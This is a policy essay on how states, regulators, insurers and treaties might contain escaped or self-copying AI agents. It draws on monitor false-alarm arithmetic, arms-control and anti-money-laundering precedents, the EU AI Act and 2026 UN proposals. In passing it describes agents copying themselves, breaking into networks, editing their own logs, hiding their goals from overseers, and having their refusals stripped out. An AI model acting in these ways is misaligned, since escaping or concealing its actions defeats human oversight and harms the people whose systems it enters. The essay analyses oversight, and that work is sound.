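Nobody has settled who should issue identifiers. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, started a group, supported by 54 governments, on identity for people and AI agents. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the agency's security standards group went from eight projects on agents to 25 in a year. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. OpenAI and Anthropic already check the identity of customers who want their most powerful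 hacking tools, but each company sets its own criteria.

Standards can specify how an agent proves its identity and what records it keeps, but as Biometric Update points out, governments still have to decide who must follow them and what happens to those who don't. Reid and colleagues say the controls they recommend depend on several things that are still missing, including identity standards for agents.

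Even a well-designed registry constrains only the operators and websites that use it. A bank will register its mail agent if other companies refuse to deal with unregistered ones, but a criminal can give an agent a stolen human login, and an agent that breaks into a server does not have to show an identifier. If the law required registration, inspectors would still need another way to find unregistered agents.

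A registry could still help defenders clean up after an escaped agent. In the earlier example with 100,000 authorised copies of a model and 100 escaped ones, a detector produced 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If 90% of the authorised copies had registered, defenders could check the registry and dismiss about 900 of the false alarms. That would leave about 200 alarms to investigate, half of them real. However, defenders would also dismiss the alarm for any escaped copy that had stolen a key.

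### A million false alarms a day

To find unregistered or misused agents, an authority could require providers and network companies to screen what agents do. Suppose people and agents have a billion harmless sessions with AI models each day, and an automatic monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or a million sessions. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, the authority would need about 21,000 reviewers working eight hours a day.

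Real threats would be hard to find among the alarms. If there are 100 dangerous sessions a day and the monitor catches 99 of them, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. An authority that automatically shut off every flagged session would interrupt a million harmless ones a day.

A second monitor could check the sessions that the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, about 1,000 false alarms and 98 real ones remain, so about one alarm in eleven is real. But the two monitors would probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a security researcher who has permission to test a company's defences.

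The same error rate causes little trouble with large training runs. If developers declare 1,000 runs a year and inspectors wrongly suspect 0.1% of them, the inspectors get one false alarm a year and have time to visit the site and talk to the staff.

Cankaya expects automatic systems to screen millions of data-centre jobs a day under an agreement between rival countries. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a bit that changed by accident. At an error rate of 0.1%, one million jobs would produce 1,000 mismatches. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated each one as a violation, but they could miss real cheating if they dismissed them all as faults. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on increasingly detailed checks to identify the cause of a mismatch.

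### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how far surveillance might have to go. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if people could have made nuclear weapons at home from easily available materials.

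According to Bostrom, such an invention would be disastrous in today's world because states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, there is no effective global government, and people have very different motives. A few people would use the weapon even if it hurt them too, so the threat of punishment would not deter everyone. The same reasoning applies to the earlier calculation for 10,000 operators.

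If the technology can't be withdrawn and there is no adequate defence against it, the remaining option is to stop almost every attempt before it succeeds. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone constantly wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings, and officers would intervene when it detected a suspicious act. He argues that effective global governance might also be necessary, because a single state without such a system could let the disaster happen.

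His argument applies only if such a technology exists, which he does not claim. He also acknowledges that a surveillance system could help a tyrant take or keep power. For AI agents, the argument would apply only if a single operator could devastate civilisation and better security could not prevent it. Nothing in the 2026 incidents or experiments comes close to meeting that condition.

Shavit objects that enforcing rules on model use at the hardware level would mean policing people's personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Scher and colleagues also consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable, even though they think advanced AI could cause human extinction. A registry of users raises a smaller version of the same problem because, as Biometric Update notes, deciding who may use advanced AI can require data on people's nationality, employer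 and professional qualifications.

A government could also use the same system to look for dissidents, and intruders who broke into it could spy on everyone it covered. Baker and colleagues warn that even verification in data centres could concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

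Scher and colleagues reply to similar criticism of their treaty that having no agreement may be worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligent AI with little public oversight. Anyone who shares that forecast has a reason to accept inspectors in data centres. It is a much weaker reason to watch everyone, because universal surveillance would itself give a few officials enormous power over the rest of the population.

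Bostrom's system would also produce false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would confront about 8,000 innocent people daily. A lower error rate would reduce that number, but it would not stop a government from changing what the system looked for.

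## What would make states and operators comply

An authority that detects a breach still has to make the offender stop. Police and courts can do this within one country, but no institution has that power over states. Governments choose whether to join a treaty and can usually leave it. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that agreements between states have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by keeping the rules than by breaking them.

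Barrett wrote about global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them. Protection from escaped agents is largely such a good, so each government is tempted to let others pay for it.

### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

How hard it is to supply a global public good depends partly on how countries' efforts combine. Barrett distinguishes three cases. With a weakest-link good, the country that does least determines the result for everyone. Smallpox eradication was one, because the disease could have spread again from any country that still had it. With a summation good, such as cuts in greenhouse gases, only the total matters. With a best-shot good, one country's effort is enough. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for Americans, and the whole world now uses them.

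Shutting off a particular hosted model is close to a best-shot good, meaning that one government's action can be enough. In June 2026 one government's letter to Anthropic ended access to two models worldwide. But operators can switch providers, so keeping a dangerous ability out of use is a weakest-link problem, which requires action from every government whose companies offer a comparable model. Only a few countries have such companies.

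Holding back open weights is also a weakest-link problem, because one publisher can supply everyone. Suppose three countries have developers who could build a certain model, and each country has a 99% chance of preventing its release. The chance that all three succeed is 97%. With 50 such countries, the chance falls to about 61%.

Self-spreading agents involve all three kinds of good. Preventing anyone from releasing one is a weakest-link problem. Slowing an agent's spread depends mostly on total effort, since each repaired machine leaves it with fewer targets. The outbreak fades once each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average, which can happen even if a few countries are negligent. A software patch or a detection tool is a best-shot good, because one company can write it for everybody.

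This matters for the fifth premise of the pessimistic argument, because preventing release and removing the last copy require universal compliance, but slowing an outbreak does not.

Governments may still neglect prevention. Barrett expected this with bioterrorism because each country receives only a fraction of the global benefit of preventing an attack and cannot rely on others to prevent one. Countries are therefore likely to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. The same incentives would lead a government to protect its own networks before restraining its operators.

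Smallpox shows that countries can overcome a weakest-link problem. International spending of about $100 million helped eradicate the disease, and eradication saves the world about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because everyone could then stop vaccinating. The campaign still nearly failed, and voluntary contributions were small. Containing AI agents has no comparable end point, because someone can always build another one.

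### Why a state might stay outside

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) analyses a game that also fits containment. Suppose ten identical states can join a regime that requires them to police their operators. Each state that joins makes every state, including itself, safer by an amount worth 2. A state that stays out keeps 5 that it would otherwise have spent on policing or lost in business.

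If no state joins, each gets 5. If all ten join, each gets 20, but a state that stays out while the other nine join gets 23. Each state gets 3 more by staying out, whatever the others do, so none joins, although every state would be better off if all of them did.

The regime may also drive operators abroad, just as polluting industries can move to countries with weaker rules, which Barrett calls "trade leakage". Suppose each member drives out business worth 1, and the states outside share it equally. The last outsider would then collect business worth 9, raising its payoff to 32. It would have the most to gain by refusing, unlike the last country with smallpox, which had the most to gain by cooperating.

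Members can change these payoffs by restricting trade with outsiders or by sharing something that outsiders cannot get, such as advanced chips or early warnings about software flaws. Outsiders will probably retaliate against trade restrictions, so suppose each such dispute lowers both sides' payoffs by 1. Suppose sharing adds 0.5 to a member's payoff for every other member. In each cell below, the first number is a state's payoff from joining and the second is its payoff from staying out.

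| | No other state joins | Six others join | All nine others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 2 or 5 | 14 or 17 | 20 or 23 |
| No measures, and operators move to outsiders | 2 or 5 | 14 or 18.5 | 20 or 32 |
| Trade penalties | −7 or 5 | 11 or 11 | 20 or 14 |
| Shared access | 2 or 5 | 17 or 17 | 24.5 or 23 |

Both measures create a tipping point. A state does better by joining if more than six others have joined, and worse if fewer have. Trade penalties are riskier for the first members, because a lone member would be in a dispute with nine countries. They may also be too weak if operators move. The last outsider would then get 23 despite the penalties, so each member's penalty would have to exceed 1.33 to make joining worthwhile.

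Barrett and Dannenberg tested such choices in a laboratory experiment. Groups tried to link trade to the public good less often when linkage required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point than when any one player could impose it. But they were more likely to coordinate successfully under the majority rule, and they earned more overall. In the ten-state example, a treaty could protect early members by imposing penalties only after eight states had joined.

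The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required a minimum number of members and banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. In 1990 its members also agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. Barrett reports that the agreement was eliminating almost 100 harmful chemicals worldwide.

A technical standard for oil tankers spread partly because coastal states had reason to turn away ships that did not meet it from their ports. Member states could likewise deny operators in countries outside the regime access to chips, cloud services or customers. That would hurt a company that sells its agents' services abroad, but it would do little to stop a published model from crossing borders, or an agent with no foreign customers from breaking into foreign machines.

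### Threats that members would carry out

A penalty changes a state's behaviour only if it is severe enough to matter and the state believes that others will impose it. Barrett explains that these conditions conflict because severe penalties usually also hurt the countries that impose them. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each credibly threaten to resume polluting if the other does. In a large group, carrying out the same threat would harm every member to punish one. Governments are very unlikely to let their own operators run unconfined agents to punish a country that refused to confine its agents, so they would need a different penalty.

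Countries that join an agreement do not always impose the penalties they have agreed on. The euro countries set limits on government borrowing, but in late 2003 they did not carry out their threat to punish violations. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States declined to ratify it.

The states in the example are identical, but real states differ greatly in power. A former chief of staff at the OECD writes in IPS Journal that a 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States from it. A small country that sheltered operators might comply if it lost access to chips. The United States has some of the largest AI providers and chip designers, so other countries would have far less to threaten it with.

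### Nuclear material and North Korea

Nuclear safeguards control uranium, plutonium and the facilities that handle them. In 2024, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. It reached full conclusions for 175 of those states (IAEA, 2025). The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have voluntary arrangements, under which the IAEA reports only on selected facilities.

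Inspectors can measure a stock of uranium and notice if some is missing. For highly enriched uranium, they aim to detect within one month the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb. In Iran, this check was overdue by July 30, 2025 (IAEA, 2025). A similar inventory would be of little use for model weights, because copying the file leaves the original in place.

North Korea shows what can happen when a government refuses inspection. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so the agency relies on satellite images and public information. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the agency saw the exterior of a new extension at the Yongbyon complex being built between mid-September and late October 2026. According to the newspaper's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*,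 the head of the IAEA told reporters in April that the country's programme was estimated at a few dozen warheads. UN sanctions have not reversed the programme.

This is a serious failure, but the other safeguards are still useful, because North Korea's uranium does not supply every other country with material for a bomb. A model published there, however, could be used by every operator in the world. The nuclear record is therefore more encouraging for rules on AI chips than for rules on model weights, because chips are scarce and inspectors can count them.

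### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Eight states declared stocks of chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes in total, and in July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that they had destroyed all of these weapons.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in 2017 and 2018. The treaty's members imposed a mild penalty in 2021 by suspending Syria's voting rights.

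Inspectors could verify the destruction of what Syria had declared, but not that it had declared everything. They also could not remove all the chlorine from a country, because water treatment and industry depend on it. General-purpose AI models pose the same problem, because a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an attacker.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to create the treaty and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted into the early 1990s. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

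Pathogens resemble software more than uranium does because they can multiply from a small sample, and the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet bioweapons programme suggests a ban without inspections may fail to restrain even a large state project, and a few people with an open-weight model would be much harder to find than such a project.

### Money laundering and the power of a public list

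The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Because money moves electronically and anyone with a bank account can misuse it, governments rely on banks and other private firms to check customers and report suspicious payments. Of these precedents, this one best fits cloud companies and AI providers, which serve millions of operators.

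Experts from other countries assess each government's laws and how well they work. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" if they have agreed to fix the problems, and puts the most serious cases on a "blacklist." As of October 30, 2026, the blacklist contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

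The FATF cannot impose sanctions itself, as a book review in Lawfare explains. The political scientist Julia Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that the FATF's lists work by warning banks and investors, who may then restrict a country's access to capital. This avoids part of the credibility problem, because banks act to protect themselves and governments do not have to agree on a punishment each time.

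*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found that grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. An IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), also found a large reduction in capital inflows, and White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* cites an estimate as high as 7.6% of GDP.

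It is less certain that this cost is what makes governments reform. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, reported results that cast doubt on the market explanation. Governments do respond in some way, though. By October 2024 the FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them had made the required reforms and left the process, according to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*. (SAMIFIN is Madagascar's financial intelligence agency.)

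The reforms have changed laws much more than practice. In 2012, 36% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, and FATF (2022) put the share at 76%. But it rated 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed as having low or moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering in the private sector. Only 9% were substantially effective at revealing who really owns companies. The FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach. An AI regime that counted the countries with containment laws could show similar progress while most operators carried on as before.

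Some governments also lack the means to comply. In October 2026, the FATF's president said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low for effectiveness (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). FATF (2024) had already announced easier listing criteria for the next round of assessments, under which these countries could get two years to make progress once under review. Penalties cannot supply trained staff or equipment, so an AI regime would probably have to pay for some countries' enforcement, as the Montreal Protocol did.

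Money laundering and self-copying agents are also both hard to stop because they move quickly. The FATF's president cited Thailand, where scammers could move stolen money out of the financial system in as little as three minutes, but the average victim did not notice the fraud for 20 hours. Peer reviews held years apart can help a country prepare, but they can't stop a transfer or an agent that moves within minutes.

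### Cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to outlaw hacking and to help one another obtain electronic evidence. It has about 80 members, not including Russia or China. A committee of members reviews how countries apply the treaty, but it cannot search computers or punish a government.

The treaty also leaves a gap in clean-up. It lets police access data stored in another member country without that country's permission if the data are public or someone with legal authority over them consents, but this does not give police a general right to delete an agent from a foreigner's computer.

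The UN General Assembly adopted a broader cybercrime convention in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It could bring in governments that reject the Budapest Convention, but it is too new to have much of a record.

| Regime | What it controls | Who holds it | Who inspects | What can follow a breach | Result so far | Resemblance to software |
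|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and facilities | Governments and companies, at over 1,300 inspected facilities | IAEA | UN sanctions | Full conclusions for 175 of 190 states in 2024; North Korea has a few dozen warheads | Low for weights, higher for AI chips |
| Chemical weapons ban | Toxic chemicals as weapons | Eight states with declared stocks; many industrial plants | OPCW | Loss of voting rights; referral to the UN | All 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks destroyed; Syria used chemical weapons after joining | Partial, because many chemicals also have peaceful uses |
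| Biological weapons ban | Pathogens and toxins as weapons | Many laboratories | Nobody | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Secret Soviet programme continued for more than 15 years | High, because pathogens multiply and have peaceful uses |
| FATF | Money laundering and terrorist financing | Banks, other firms and their customers in about 200 jurisdictions | Experts from other countries | Public listing; banks may cut ties | Satisfactory laws rose from 36% to 76% of countries; 97% of those assessed rated low or moderate on private-sector prevention | High, because transfers are fast and private firms do the checking |
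| Budapest Convention | Computer crime and electronic evidence | Anyone with a computer | Nobody; members review one another's laws | Diplomatic pressure | About 80 members; effect on crime unknown | Covers misuse of software directly |
| UN cybercrime convention | Computer crime and electronic evidence | Anyone with a computer | Nobody | Diplomatic pressure | Too new to judge | Covers misuse of software directly |

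The regimes in this table with the strongest inspections control physical things held in a limited number of places. The regimes closest to software reach far more people but rely on national police or private firms. An agreement on agents would probably have to combine both approaches, with inspectors for large data centres and duties on cloud companies to cover everyone else.

### Liability and insurance

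Governments can also pressure operators through the courts and the market. If an operator must pay for the harm its agent causes, precautions can save it money. Suppose a bank's agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 million in damage, and a monitoring system that costs $50,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.01%. The system would reduce the bank's expected liability by $90,000 a year, which is $40,000 more than it costs.

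But if victims can trace the harm to the bank only half the time, the saving falls to $45,000, and the bank has no financial reason to buy the system. The incentive is even weaker for a hobbyist who can pay no more than the $100,000 they own. The same precaution would save the hobbyist only about $90 a year, although the victims would suffer just as much.

Insurance can make the bank careless, because somebody else pays for the damage. Insurers avoid this by charging careful customers less or by refusing to cover careless ones. An adviser to companies on AI, writing in Observer, notes that insurers against cyberattacks began requiring multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for cover and renewal, and that companies adopted it to stay insured.

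This is a good example of financial pressure changing a security practice, but the article gives no adoption figures. Companies also had other reasons to improve their logins, including the attacks themselves, so it is unknown how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

Insuring agents may be harder because many operators share the same flaws. In the earlier example, 10,000 operators had an average of ten failures a year whether their flaws were separate or shared. If each failure cost an insurer $1 million, separate flaws would lead to claims of about $10 million a year. A flaw shared by all the operators would cost the same on average, but the insurer would face $10 billion in claims at once. The insurer would need enormous reserves, or it would have to exclude such failures and lose its influence over one of the largest risks.

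### Audits and large buyers

An insurer also has to know whether a customer's controls work. The Observer article describes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and other companies helped develop. Independent auditors check whether a company meets it, and insurers have begun to write policies that depend on it.

The 1995 collapse of the British bank Barings shows why audits have to be independent. Nick Leeson, a trader at the bank, hid losses of about £827 million while also running the office that recorded his trades. An internal audit had identified this weakness the year before, but managers did not fix it promptly. An agent that can edit the only log of its own actions creates a similar risk. The remedy would be to keep the log where the agent can't change it and to require a second approval for important actions.

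Large customers can write such requirements into their contracts. A hospital group could refuse to buy an agent unless the seller provided independent test results, gave access to evidence after an incident and corrected any failures. The contract could let the group suspend a faulty agent until the seller fixed it. Smaller customers would benefit if the seller built the same protections into its standard product. But antitrust law limits how far competing buyers can agree on joint terms, and buyers who want an agent quickly may accept weak ones.

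Audits and contracts also depend on companies' willingness to report failures, even though reporting them may drive customers away. Since 2002, banks have pooled anonymous records of their operational losses through an association called ORX, whose banking database now holds more than a million events. AI operators have no agreed definition of an incident for such a database.

Governments can hide failures too. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, China at first kept the disease secret, which helped it spread abroad. Barrett notes that the international rules then in force required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A list of reportable AI incidents could have the same flaw if it covered only known kinds of failure.

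Anti-money-laundering rules are a broader test of making private firms do the checking. American banks must have internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer, staff training and continuing checks on customers. Across the countries it assessed, FATF found that large multinational financial institutions generally understood their risks and had more effective controls, while small financial firms, estate agents, lawyers and accountants generally did poorly. If AI operators responded similarly, a bank's mail agent would become safer much sooner than an agent at a small company that nobody inspects.

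### Criminals, hobbyists and intelligence services

All these pressures work on organisations that have something to lose and can be found. A criminal running a stolen model will not apply for insurance or let an auditor see the logs. Police can still pressure the cloud and payment companies that criminals use, but a criminal can use another person's account, and few countries reliably reveal who owns a company.

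Hobbyists are usually willing to obey the law, but they have no corporate customers and may never have heard of an audit standard. Safer default settings could reach many of them without enforcement. A commercial seller might adopt these settings to satisfy its large customers, but the volunteers behind an open-source program do not depend on such customers.

Intelligence services have money and expert staff, but they may want agents that break into other people's systems. A government that buys such an agent will not use its purchasing power to forbid intrusion. Victims abroad can rarely sue that government successfully, and secrecy laws keep outside auditors away. Other governments could impose sanctions, but many run their own intelligence services and would be reluctant to accept rules that let foreigners inspect those services.

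## Legal powers that exist and international bodies that are proposed

Several regulators can give orders to the companies that make AI models, though none can do so to a foreign intelligence service. The European Commission has the broadest of these powers, which come from the EU's 2024 AI Act. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

### What the European Commission can order

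Most agents run on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The AI Act places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which is ten times the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. These providers must test their models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights against theft and report serious incidents.

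The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

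These rules apply to an American or Chinese provider as soon as it puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The threat of a fine works best against a company with European customers. A foreign developer that publishes weights and has no staff or sales in Europe could ignore the fine, and a recall order would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

The Commission has much less power over operators. Most of the duties the act places on them apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, so a bank's mail agent may fall outside them. The act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, and military and national security uses. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which limits how far it applies to the kind of test in which the 2026 incidents happened.

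A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from an open model does not normally take on a provider's duties either. The Commission's guidelines suggest that someone takes on those duties only by retraining a model with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, a third of the original computing would take 16 H100s more than 16 years.

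The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, nevertheless said in October that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Her view is plausible for hosted models, since the Commission could order a provider to withdraw one and the provider could do it within a day, as Anthropic did in June. It is much less plausible for copies on private machines or for attacks from outside Europe. An evaluation would also take far longer than the 30 to 60 minutes in which Palisade's agents copied themselves. Less than three weeks before Virkkunen spoke, the Commission's president had signed a call to explore a new international institution.

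### Voluntary promises and state law in the United States

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but CNA reports that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A separate process under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, according to Biometric Update's account of a comparison of national rules by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University.

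The federal government can still compel AI companies under other laws, as the export-control letter about Fable 5 showed. It can also influence who inspects their models. Until October 11, the administration blocked American laboratories from giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing.

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers with the fullest duties, because those duties start at $500 million in revenue. The law puts no duties on people who only run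 an agent.

President Trump rejects binding international limits. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that he said at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19 that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation that controlled or stifled AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand", according to IPS Journal. This is a fair warning against detailed technical rules that soon go out of date, and it also supports compulsory incident reports, since regulators need them to learn how agents fail.

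The administration wants AI companies to remain liable for damage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* that one laboratory asked the government to relieve it of liability, and that the government will not. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, calls liability "the first line of defence".

### China's control of AI services

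China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must restrict or cut off users who break the law with a service, and report them. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

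Regulators can use these powers to stop a hosted agent quickly inside China. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public, so they don't cover a company's internal agent. Other Chinese laws still apply to what that agent does. The measures also give regulators no way to recall Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 from computers abroad.

### The UN panel's brief and Guterres's response

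The UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 independent experts on AI in August 2025. The panel's preliminary report describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel can assess evidence but cannot issue rules, send inspectors or punish anyone.

On September 21, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's default explanation of the incident is that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, because such agents might plan around future safeguards.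 The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. In the UN, the Security Council is mainly responsible for collective security, and the United States and China can each veto action there.

The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (People's Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). On November 23 he asked member states to develop the framework within a year (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He has not said who would carry out the oversight, and he has no power to make governments accept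 it.

### The call led by Finland and Norway

Finland and Norway launched a separate appeal on the day the panel released its brief. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 signatures. Two are from Finland and one is from the European Commission, so it represents 20 countries, though news reports often give the number as 22. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

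The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain levels of ability. The call is not binding, creates no agency and sets none of these levels, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

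Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA has its own inspectors, but an institution that "enables" verification might only agree on methods for others to use. The call doesn't mention attribution or penalties. A meeting that only a new level of ability can trigger might never deal with self-copying agents, because the experiments of 2026 used small models that were far from the most capable.

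The founders are flexible about where the institution would belong. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN but does not want countries to reject the institution because of its UN ties. Støre considers the G7 and G20 more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. A smaller group could agree faster, but many countries where people run agents would have no vote.

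### Singapore's convention and the Paris Declaration

Five days after the call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification, which he treated as separate jobs. Because countries do not trust one another, he would begin with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. Biometric Update notes that it remains unclear whether one country would accept another's evaluation and whether an international body would have any enforcement powers of its own.

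Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on November 9. The signatories included Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the American or Chinese government. The developers promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This would cover a bank's hosted agent but not a hobbyist's own copy of a model. The developers also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, which means altering a model to remove its refusals, but did not commit to a remedy.

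The Paris signatories want early warning of serious incidents and a common way of classifying them. Oversight would stay with national authorities, and the declaration contains no penalties. It leaves open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

### The scientists' letter

On October 13, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body aimed more directly at containment. According to CNA, it would set industry-wide containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually be public. The scientists consider voluntary commitments inadequate and want advanced models kept off outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

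Unlike the existing incident database, such a registry could show how often operators lose control of agents, if it also recorded how many agents were running. Anthropic took months to find its own incidents, so a duty to search old records may matter as much as a duty to report.

The standards are for organisations that develop or test cyber-capable models. Those organisations had the best-documented failures of 2026, so it makes sense to start with them. Such a rule would not cover an ordinary operator who downloads a finished model unless governments extended it. Yann LeCun did not sign. He blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering failures, but a containment standard is also a sensible response to poor engineering.

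### The line between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as hoping that the two sides will also share methods for testing advanced models before release.

The channel would mainly help with attribution. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face. An American official could call Beijing and explain that the break-in was an accident, perhaps before China retaliated. But the official could only pass on what OpenAI knew, and OpenAI took a week to connect the real attack with its own agents. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear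 how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear what counts as an incident, so one side might report only attacks on infrastructure while the other expects to hear about a stolen model.

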